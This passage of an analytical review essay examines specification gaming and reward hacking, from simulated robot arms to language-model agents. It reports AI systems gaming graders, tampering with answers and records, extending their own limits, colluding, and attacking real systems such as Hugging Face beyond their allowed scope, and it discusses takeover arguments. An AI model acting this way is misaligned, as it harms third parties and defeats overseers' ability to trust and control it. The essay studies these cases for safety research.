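Lyu and colleagues varied the problems rather than the agent's strength. But a problem that is hard for a weak agent may be easy for a strong one, so their result suggests that exploitation could decline as agents improve at a fixed task and return when people give them harder tasks. This would fit SpecBench, where the gap shrank as models became more capable and grew as tasks became larger. It would not by itself explain exploits that score higher than the intended behaviour even for an agent that has mastered the task, such as the cars that never merged.

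### Which kinds of "worse" increased

The table sorts the main results by the first three meanings of "worse". It leaves out harm, which none of these studies measured.

| Study | Change in capability | Frequency of exploits | True reward | Difficulty of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Larger networks | Exploitation appeared in five of nine settings | Fell in those five, suddenly in four | Detectors were unreliable, but the study did not compare network sizes |
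| Klissarov and colleagues | Better exploration, with an added reward | Rose from none to most of the agent's successes | No clear loss, since earlier agents rarely or never found the oracle | The success rate hid the exploit, but watching the agent revealed it |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | More optimisation on the drawer task | Rose from 14% to 25% of attempts | Success rate rose | A rising success rate hid the exploit |
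| Zhao and colleagues | Higher exam scores | Deliberate exploits were rare | Rose, as measured by hidden tests | Visible tests hid the gap for weak and strong models alike |
| Zhao and colleagues | More search | Not counted separately | The gap did not reliably close | Visible scores stayed high |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning training | Rose by 32% to 170% | Not measured | Models mentioned relevant loopholes more often, which may make exploits easier to notice |
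| Luo, Luu and colleagues | Newer releases | Rose, then fell sharply | Not measured | Ordinary scores counted exploits as passes |

Exploit frequency and true reward can rise together. On the drawer task, the trained arm succeeded more often and also opened the wrong drawer more often, while fewer of its attempts achieved nothing. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If a success scores 1, opening the wrong drawer scores -1 and other failures score 0, the 10.2-point rise in successes and the 10.9-point rise in wrong drawers opened almost cancel out. If the wrong drawer contains something fragile, the untrained arm is better.

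Harm depends on what an agent can access as well as how often it exploits flaws. A hallucinated oracle affects only a game, but the same kind of faulty check could matter a great deal if the agent controlled a machine or could access other people's computers. Exploit rates from closed tests can't establish how dangerous a stronger agent would be, so incidents on real systems need separate study.

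## Checking whether the cause exists outside the simulator

Some exploits can only happen in a simulator. Nobody can push a real ramp through a solid wall or surf on a real box as the hide-and-seek agents did. If every exploit depended on errors in the simulated physics, the problem would disappear once an agent left the simulator, and it would be largely correct to treat exploits as bugs.

Krakovna and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. Faulty physics made the slide possible, but they trace the problem to a "failure of abstraction". The designers had specified the task on the false assumption that simulated bodies would move as real ones do. Designers of real systems also work from a simplified picture of the agent's environment. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-directing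 system whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. A clever enough agent might find one. The designers may never have stated or even thought of the assumption, and they will overlook more such details as tasks grow more complex.

An agent in the real world may also be able to alter its own objective, which always has some physical form, such as a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. Their examples in 2020 were hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues report a small real one involving Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. A separate program checks the results. Some of the generated programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

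The false-assumption argument is hard to refute, partly because one can attribute almost any exploit to a designer's false assumption, including the wrong reference point on the brick. People certainly make false assumptions about the real world too, but it is unclear whether optimisation finds and uses them when there is no faulty physics engine to exploit.

### A circuit that became a radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell published an experiment that used a real circuit board instead of a simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount that the pair used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from transistors and programmable switches. They left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's frequency, to force an unusual design. Circuits scored higher for producing any measurable signal, matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and holding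 that frequency steady.

One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The metal tracks on the board were acting as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

Two features of the score made this possible. It rewarded any output, even noise, so that early candidates could be improved, much as Popov and colleagues rewarded their arm for approaching the brick. It also sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A radio signal that stayed steady for that long could pass as an oscillator's output.

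These look like ordinary faults in a scoring rule, and a longer sample might have exposed this circuit. But the researchers had also assumed that the circuit would generate its own signal. A typical circuit simulator would have made that assumption true by leaving out the other computers in the room, so the exploit was possible in the real laboratory but would not have been possible in the simulator.

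Optimisation has far less opportunity to find exploits on a physical arm, because the arm can't test thousands of candidates in a few minutes. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm took 20 steps per second of simulated time. At that pace, a single real arm running continuously would need nearly six days for ten million steps, and about 144 years for the 91 billion steps that the hide-and-seek agents took to learn box surfing. People are also likely to be nearby resetting the objects, and they would notice if the table had moved. Engineers may therefore see fewer exploits on real arms even if just as many are possible.

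### A plasma controller that strained its machine

The second physical case involves a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place. Degrave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said the physicists had not thought this possible. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

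The network held the plasma partly with coils that the physicists had intended for another purpose, which put considerable mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared something would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller held the plasma without the strain.

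This only loosely fits the definition of an exploit, since the plasma really was stable. The physicists took a limit on strain for granted, and the objective didn't include one. The repair supports reading the case as a bug, because it took one change and no further problem has been reported. But the strategy worked on a real reactor, so the case also supports Krakovna and colleagues' argument that the fault can lie in what designers leave unstated.

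Discovering the omission is riskier with a tokamak than with a simulated arm. A simulated arm that slams into a table wastes some computing time, but the tokamak team needed experts who could recognise the strain before it damaged the machine.

### Which exploits could happen on a real bench

Nobody appears to have tried to reproduce the manipulation exploits on physical equipment, so the entries in the following table are inferred from how each exploit worked. The table also includes two exploits from hide-and-seek for comparison.

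| Exploit | Possible on a real bench? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Yes | A program that measures the height of the wrong point on the brick |
| Moved table | Yes | A table that can slide, a strong enough arm and a target that stays fixed in the room |
| Pushing instead of grasping | Yes | A check that considers only where the object ends up |
| Hand between camera and object | Yes | A judge who sees the scene from one angle |
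| Gripper forced open | Uncertain | Disabled fingers that give way without breaking |
| Box surfing | No | An agent that can propel itself without pushing against anything |
| Ramp pushed through a wall | No | Solid objects that pass through each other |

Four of the five manipulation exploits need no faulty physics. If a policy trained in a simulator relies on impossible physics, it will fail on a real robot, and the engineers will probably notice. But if it learned to satisfy a faulty reward with physically possible movements, the real robot can make the same movements.

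### Robots trained on learned rewards

A simulator records exactly where every object is, but a real robot usually has only cameras and other sensors, so engineers increasingly use learned reward models such as Robometer. These models don't simulate physics, so they can't introduce physics errors, but they can give the wrong score to what the cameras show.

Luo, Xu and colleagues, whose simulated arm learned to open the wrong drawer more often, also tested their policies on a real arm, the commercial Franka Research 3. They fine-tuned the policies only in simulation, then ran 120 trials of each kind on the real arm.

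| Reward used for fine-tuning | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Fine-tuning on Robometer nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures, and the arm then opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The gap of 14.2 percentage points between Robometer and the simulator's own record has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. This is the most direct evidence that a manipulation exploit can carry over from a simulator to a real robot. It doesn't show that a robot would discover the exploit by practising on real equipment.

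The problem occurs with more than one reward model. In simulation, fine-tuning on another model, RoboReward-8B, raised successes by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's published training recipe penalizes the arm slightly for each step and ends the attempt once the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. With that recipe, successes rose by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the recipe's stopping test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes.

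The last row of the table shows a repair that needs no human labels. Luo, Xu and colleagues rescored each attempt on images redrawn so that every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original position. If the arm had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the redrawn images showed the upper drawer untouched, so opening it no longer looked like progress. In simulation, this kept the gain in successes, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error.

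This supports the bug reading, because the researchers identified a cause and removed its effect without losing performance. However, the repair only covers mistakes in which the arm moves objects that the instruction doesn't name. An arm could still earn a high score by handling the right drawer in a way that only looked successful. Redrawing the scene is also much easier in a simulator than from a real camera's images.

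Learned rewards have another weakness that hand-written rewards don't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models that combine vision and language can give contradictory rewards to the same robot movement when someone rewords the instruction. A reward model that passes a test with one wording may therefore reward the wrong behaviour with another. This isn't an exploit in itself, because a policy can't choose the wording of its instructions.

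### Simulators that engineers did not write

Engineers have also begun to replace hand-written simulators with learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the result of each action. These models have simulator faults too, but in a different form.

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2018 when they trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game *Doom*. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear. The real game doesn't have this weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that an agent can score well by reaching situations that the model predicts poorly because they are unlike its training data.

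Robotics researchers report similar trouble with policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *WoVR* (2026) describes learned world models that produce plausible but physically incorrect video, which gives a policy credit for successes that would not have happened. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit a model's biases instead of learning actions that work on a real robot. *WoVR+* (2026) adds that a policy that explores too randomly can make the false predictions worse.

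All three present this as an engineering problem and propose ways to manage it. *WoVR* restricts how training interacts with the unreliable model, and its policies succeeded more often both in simulation and on several real robots. This supports the bug reading's prediction that careful design can contain the damage. Still, an error in a learned model is harder to fix than a sliding table, because there is no line of code to correct. The model is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and a search for high scores may lead there.

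### What a language model knows that the arm did not

The brick-stacking arm's observations contained no information that anyone wanted a stack. A language model, however, receives its task in words, and it has learned a great deal from human writing about what people usually mean by such words. If asked whether turning a brick over counts as picking it up, a current model would almost certainly answer no.

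This knowledge could prevent many exploits. The tokamak team never told its controller to avoid straining the machine, but a language model that had learned about tokamaks might have avoided doing so anyway. Such a model could also report that a test was faulty or a task impossible, which a simulated arm's policy cannot do. Krakovna and colleagues asked whether anyone could design agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of gaming them. A model that can infer the designer's intention is an obvious candidate for such an agent.

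An agent that can state what its designer intended will not necessarily act on it. Training that rewards a model for passing tests strengthens whatever behaviour passes them, even if the model could explain why the designer would object. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told language models not to use particular exploits, most used them less often but did not stop.

Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier hope that exploits were a symptom of narrow systems without common sense. They argue that newer models have not ended exploits and can even "supercharge" them. Their cases are better evidence that exploits persist than that newer models make them worse, because several involve a language model inside a larger search. In one, a model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described simple code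 as needing advanced skills, and the second model's labels repeated those descriptions. A search program was collecting puzzles by label, so the misleading comments could have spread because they filled empty categories, regardless of what the first model understood.

The AI Scientist, a system built to carry out whole research projects, is a clearer example. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment ran out of time, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were occasional and easy to spot and patch.

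The flipped brick shows that the reward had a gap and that the agent learned to exploit it, so the natural remedy is a better reward. If an agent exploits a reward despite knowing what the designer wants, spelling out the intention more fully may change little, because the agent did not lack that information. Its behaviour is evidence about what training has taught it to do with its knowledge. An agent that can predict people's objections may also be able to conceal what it did, whereas the agent with the hovering hand misled its viewers without needing to represent them.

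It is often hard to tell from a single incident whether an agent misunderstood what it was meant to do, misjudged its situation, or understood both and went ahead anyway. The agent's written explanation helps, but it can be incomplete or wrong. A better test is to change what the agent knows and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Incidents on real systems in 2026

The clearest evidence of agents acting against an intention they recognised comes from an OpenAI test in July 2026. The benchmark required agents to break into target programs and retrieve hidden data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

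The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help one another. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with those records. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

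These agents had already worked out the hidden data but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they had. With a simulated arm, comparing reward totals often predicts which exploit training will favour. It would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents acted on explicit but mistaken beliefs about the scorer rather than on the actual scoring rule.

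Part of the incident still fits the bug explanation, because the impossible tasks and the failed isolation were mistakes that engineers can correct. The impossible tasks probably set off much of the cheating. METR analysed the records using AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and it did not examine how the behaviour arose during training. The incident therefore doesn't establish that faulty training rewards were the cause.

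Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases. Claude models worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld some details to protect the organisations involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A restriction on a website usually shows what its owner wants, so it is hard to attribute these cases entirely to missing information. The descriptions are too short to show whether the models recognised each restriction as one they should respect.

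A separate assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 comes closest to distinguishing whether a model knows what was intended from whether it is willing to follow that intention. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

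In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that the internet they could see was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models also tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued the task recklessly. The company changed its view because of experiments, not new facts about the configuration error, and the change resembles the disagreement between the bug reading and the optimisation reading.

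In those experiments, researchers restarted the models partway through an incident with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better information about the intention did reduce the behaviour in this model. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led Claude Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

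How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the opportunities an agent has. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about, but in most of those records the models probably had little chance to cause one. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In those tests, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

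Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but adds that its models should behave well even when such protections fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment. The models may also be improving. In a simulated re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

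## Judging which arguments about advanced AI the cases support

The way people collected the published exploits affects what they can show about advanced AI. Krakovna's running list began with *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), a post that merged several older lists and invited readers to submit interesting examples it lacked. A behaviour qualified only if it was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list had about 60 entries by 2020, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports more than 70.

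The list can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the training runs without exploits. A hypothetical list of 60 exploits would look the same whether they came from 600 runs, a rate of one in ten, or from 600,000, a rate of one in ten thousand.

Dharna and colleagues took more care over their sources. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. They also mostly left out staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave, which lets them answer the complaint that researchers provoked the behaviour. The anecdotes are still a selected sample, because researchers whose training runs went as planned had no story to contribute. The 26 also include welcome surprises, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that broke the conventions of human play and helped to win the game, so the total isn't a count of exploits. A tendency toward unexpected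 behaviour may well be "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 selected anecdotes can't demonstrate this, as Dharna and colleagues hope their work does.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a field that relied too heavily on evidence of this kind. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes wrote down the most impressive signs, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird". They did not work out how often apt combinations would arise by chance. The research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with another chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

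Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tell this story to criticise research on "scheming", which means AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They don't dispute specification gaming, and they cite the large literature on it as one reason to think scheming is possible. But their objection to anecdotes reported without counts also applies to exploits.

### How much an anecdote should change

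Evidence favours one reading over the other only to the extent that one reading made it more likely. Both readings predict that simulated arms will sometimes exploit faulty rewards. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and judges that toy exploits were 95% likely if the optimisation reading is right and 90% likely if the bug reading is right. On these invented figures, the probability of the optimisation reading becomes

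0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The reader has moved from 50% to 51%.

Repeating the calculation for every entry in a list would be a mistake. Sixty repetitions would raise the reader's confidence to 96%, but the cases aren't independent, since many share the same simulators and the same style of reward. More importantly, the compilers kept only exploits, so every entry is certain to be an exploit under either reading, and the sixtieth provides almost no evidence for one reading over the other.

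A finding is much stronger evidence when it is more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose a rise in exploitation with capability is 60% likely under the optimisation reading and 20% likely under the bug reading. A reader who starts at even odds and then observes that rise should give the optimisation reading a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%. The actual comparisons of weaker and stronger agents gave mixed results, so they should change the reader's view less. If such a mixed record is 50% likely under one reading and 40% likely under the other, the probability of the first reading rises from 50% to only about 56%.

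The anecdotes do matter to someone who had thought exploits improbable. A reader who believed that competent designers get simple rewards right might have given toy exploits only a 30% chance under the bug reading. The first well-documented case would move them from 50% to 76%. One reviewer of the 2018 list valued it as a "proof of concept" that something can go wrong.

### The claims between a flipped brick and a catastrophe

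Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give one of the fullest arguments linking a manipulation exploit to humanity losing control. They use the hovering hand to show that human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. They then imagine a future system, trained on a great deal of data and refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

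They argue that as such a system learns about the world, it will also learn to use facts about itself and its supervisors, an ability they call situational awareness. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. A system with this knowledge could behave well most of the time and exploit errors only when it predicts nobody will notice. Training might also give it unintended goals that carry over to new situations. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help with many such goals, so the system would probably do both.

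The hand example supports only the start of this argument. The hand's policy did not need any information about the viewers, and the later steps depend on evidence from other systems and on reasoning about systems that nobody had built. The table separates the claims that this kind of argument needs.

| Claim | What the manipulation cases contribute |
|---|---|
| Agents can satisfy written objectives in unintended ways | Proof by example |
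| This happens often | Very little, since nobody counted the ordinary runs |
| It gets worse as agents become more capable | Very little, since the designers did not compare weaker and stronger agents |
| It escapes notice | One relevant case, the hovering hand, which the designers did notice |
| Trained agents come to pursue reward or another unintended goal | Almost nothing |
| The result is catastrophic | Nothing directly |

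Proving the first claim makes the last only slightly more likely. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a 90% chance and each of the other five a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 2.8%, and certainty about the first raises it only to 3.1%. These figures are invented, and multiplying them in this way can understate the danger, because a catastrophe might not require every claim to be true. For example, exploits needn't be common if a single powerful agent could do the damage.

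### Common exploits and hidden ones

Cases in which many people or several methods ran into the same exploit are better evidence that exploits are common. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 *NetHack* competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of progressing towards the end of the game. They also describe simulated creatures from the 1990s that Karl Sims selected for speed, and that grew tall and fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks. Exploits therefore don't depend on one algorithm or one careless designer. But the falling creatures and their successors had similar tasks, so these cases are less independent than they look.

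Hadshar calls specification gaming well established and says people game targets in much the same way in economics, education and healthcare. Most of the clear AI examples come from toy settings, but Hadshar also cites a healthcare screening system deployed in 2019, which used predicted costs to estimate how sick patients were. Because unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The case shows that a bad proxy can hurt people in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that optimisation finds loopholes, because the system predicted costs as designed and took no actions to raise a score.

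Another argument for expecting bad behaviour is that far more policies could earn a high reward for the wrong reasons than for the right ones, so training is likely to produce one of the wrong ones. The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects this reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he quotes a counterexample from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost every mathematical function that fits a set of four-digit addition problems gives wrong answers to new ones, yet neural networks trained on such problems learn to add. The number of bad policies therefore doesn't determine which policies training finds. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't establish which policies training finds either.

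The lists are an even worse guide to how often exploits go undetected, because they cannot include exploits that nobody noticed. One case that Dharna and colleagues describe shows how hard an exploit can be to detect. Developers trained a system called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs that matched the originals. A map cannot show all the detail in a photograph, but Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that the system hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern. In one example it restored black dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. Hiding the detail did not require any awareness of being observed, because training also penalised maps that didn't resemble real ones and so favoured a pattern too faint to spoil the map's appearance.

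Ngo and colleagues expect concealment to get worse once agents understand their supervisors. Penalising the exploits that supervisors catch may teach an agent which ones they miss, and supervisors will struggle to tell this apart from real improvement. The Gemini training run is a small example, since hacks the model discussed openly became less common while unmentioned ones became more common, although the penalty there applied to the model's reasoning.

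Hadshar, however, argues that a faulty goal can cause large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough that people still deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then leads to behaviour extremely far from what they intended. The flipped brick meets neither condition, because nobody would deploy that arm and it would do little damage if deployed.

### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that trained agents generally don't pursue reward, and that reward instead shapes an agent during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. His argument challenges the natural description of the arm as wanting reward, and the inference drawn from it that a cleverer arm would want reward too and go to greater lengths to get it.

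The argument rests on how the algorithms work. In policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, each update changes the network's parameters roughly in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A large positive A makes the action much more likely and a negative A makes it less likely, so reward controls the size and direction of the change. The formula gives no reason to expect the policy to represent reward or value it.

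The brick-stacking arm learned by a different method, in which a critic network estimates future reward, but the critic is used only in training. The arm would still flip the brick if an engineer deleted the critic afterwards. If the engineer also corrected the reward function without further training, the arm would keep flipping, because it observes only joints, positions and distances. An agent that pursued reward for its own sake would change its behaviour once it learned that flipping no longer earned reward.

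Turner applies the same reasoning to the *CoastRunners* boat, which circled the lagoon because training had directly reinforced circling. People who fear that a future AI will set out to increase its own reward signal usually mean that it will decide to do this without training ever having reinforced it. Turner objects to treating the boat as evidence for that fear merely because people call both behaviors reward hacking.

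Turner's argument has limits that matter more now than when he made it. The 2024 essay excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning in rich environments, Turner agreed that it could be dangerous, since a system trained to act as an agent may well become one. Language models, unlike simulated arms, are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

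### A test of whether models follow the grader

The test for reward-seeking works by changing what a model believes about reward, so it can be run on language models but not on the brick arm, which had no such beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies were then given a coding exercise in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing the task.

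| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in the grader's favour grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. A model that sided with its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences about programming style also tended to influence the model more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied. The model's sensitivity to other parties' preferences changed comparatively little.

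Højmark and colleagues also tested an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, after other researchers had trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 points. Practice at exploiting tests may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general. The experiments with simulated arms could not provide evidence of this kind of link between exploits and unintended goals.

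These results don't show that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it treats approval as an end or as a means to something else. They also expect reward-seeking to vary between kinds of task. Because the versions they tested had no safety training, the figures may not apply to the o3 that people used.

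Looking only for reward-seeking may also be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a wider family of motives, all centred on performing well in training and evaluations, and describes how they might lead to humans losing power. It calls this analysis speculative and says the misbehaviour of current models is still "somewhat incoherent". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of the other motives in this family are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

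An agent can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Training had more boxes than keys. When researchers moved the agent to a world with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could no longer use. The manipulation exploits arose from faults in the reward or the environment, so they are not evidence for or against goal misgeneralisation. Hadshar found the evidence for it much weaker than for specification gaming. All the examples came from demonstrations, and researchers could observe what an agent did but not what goal, if any, it had learned.

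### Whether an exploit needs bad intent to count

People also disagree about whether an exploit is evidence of anything worrying if the agent meant no harm. In an online debate about experiments in which language models played chess against a much stronger program, one critic argued that an agent's response to bad instructions reveals little about the agent. In the critic's example, someone waves at a pile of branches and tells landscapers to clear it away. If they also remove an unlabelled sculpture made of twigs, the fault lies with the person who gave the instructions. Another participant replied that nobody had ever applied this standard to the *CoastRunners* boat, which people learned from without thinking it was malicious.

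The two were defending different conclusions. An exploit can show that an objective had a gap regardless of what the agent knew, so the boat and the brick are good evidence of such gaps. An exploit can show something about the agent's own tendencies only if the agent had the information it needed to do what people wanted. The arm's only information about its task was the reward, so its exploit is a clear example of bad instructions.

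Even when an agent has that information, researchers need to rule out more ordinary explanations. Summerfield and colleagues report that o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games in the chess experiments, and they accept this as hacking. But the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, reasoning that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally have been playing badly.

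The absence of bad intent is not much reassurance, however. The controller in Lausanne did not need to intend harm to strain the tokamak. Intent matters mainly for predicting what an agent will do after someone fixes the flaw it exploited. An agent that was merely following a faulty reward has no reason to look for a way around the fix.

### From unintended goals to catastrophe

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual argument for catastrophe. It claims that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future. Grace lists gaps in this argument but allows that someone may be able to fill them.

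One gap in the argument is the meaning of "goal-directed". The argument depends on systems that seize any effective opportunity to get what they want. Grace points out that a system could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without ever searching for strange new ways to succeed. The brick-stacking policy is much closer to this kind of system, since it only converts each observation into nine speeds. The search that found the flip happened during training and ended with it. The agents people now use differ from the simulated arms because they plan and experiment while they work, so they can keep searching after training.

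Grace also doubts that small errors in an agent's values would be disastrous. She argues that people who write down human values from memory may leave out something essential, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors; computer-generated faces, for example, almost always have noses. In the manipulation cases, a programmer wrote the brick's reward by hand, and it failed as Grace would expect. But the hovering hand's reward came from human judgments, and it too missed the essential part of the task. Learning from examples doesn't guarantee small errors when the people providing them overlook the same thing.

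A third gap is that only long-term goals give an agent much reason to accumulate power. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources. Each of the brick arm's attempts lasted 7.5 seconds, so nothing it did could bring it reward after that. Grace accepts that people might deliberately train systems to have longer-term goals.

Hadshar's review of the evidence up to 2023 finds it worrying but inconclusive. Hadshar argues that it does not justify certainty either that misaligned power-seeking is a major threat to humanity's future or that it is no threat at all. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, though no known case had been catastrophic. The case for power-seeking rested on theory, with no convincing real-world example. The review also drew on interviews with six existential-risk researchers, but with no sceptics.

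For several of the six, existing examples were only a small part of their reasons for concern. Krakovna, who compiled the best-known list of examples, put about 60% of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40% on empirical examples, but said the figures were partly a guess. Debunking a few entries on the list, or adding more, should not greatly change the mind of someone who relies more on theory.

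One of the main contributors to that theory has since stopped supporting part of it. Hadshar cites theorems by Turner and colleagues showing that, for most possible reward functions, the best policy keeps a range of options open, which they treat as a form of power. By 2024 Turner called this work an irrelevant counting argument and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on it. The theorems are still true, but they don't show which agents training produces. Turner still worries about people building autonomous agents and giving them large-scale projects, about governments misusing AI, and about competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines.

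The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to unsanctioned power-seeking than anything Hadshar could cite. But the agents mainly sought information about a scoring program, not lasting control over anyone, and the attack did not cause a catastrophe.

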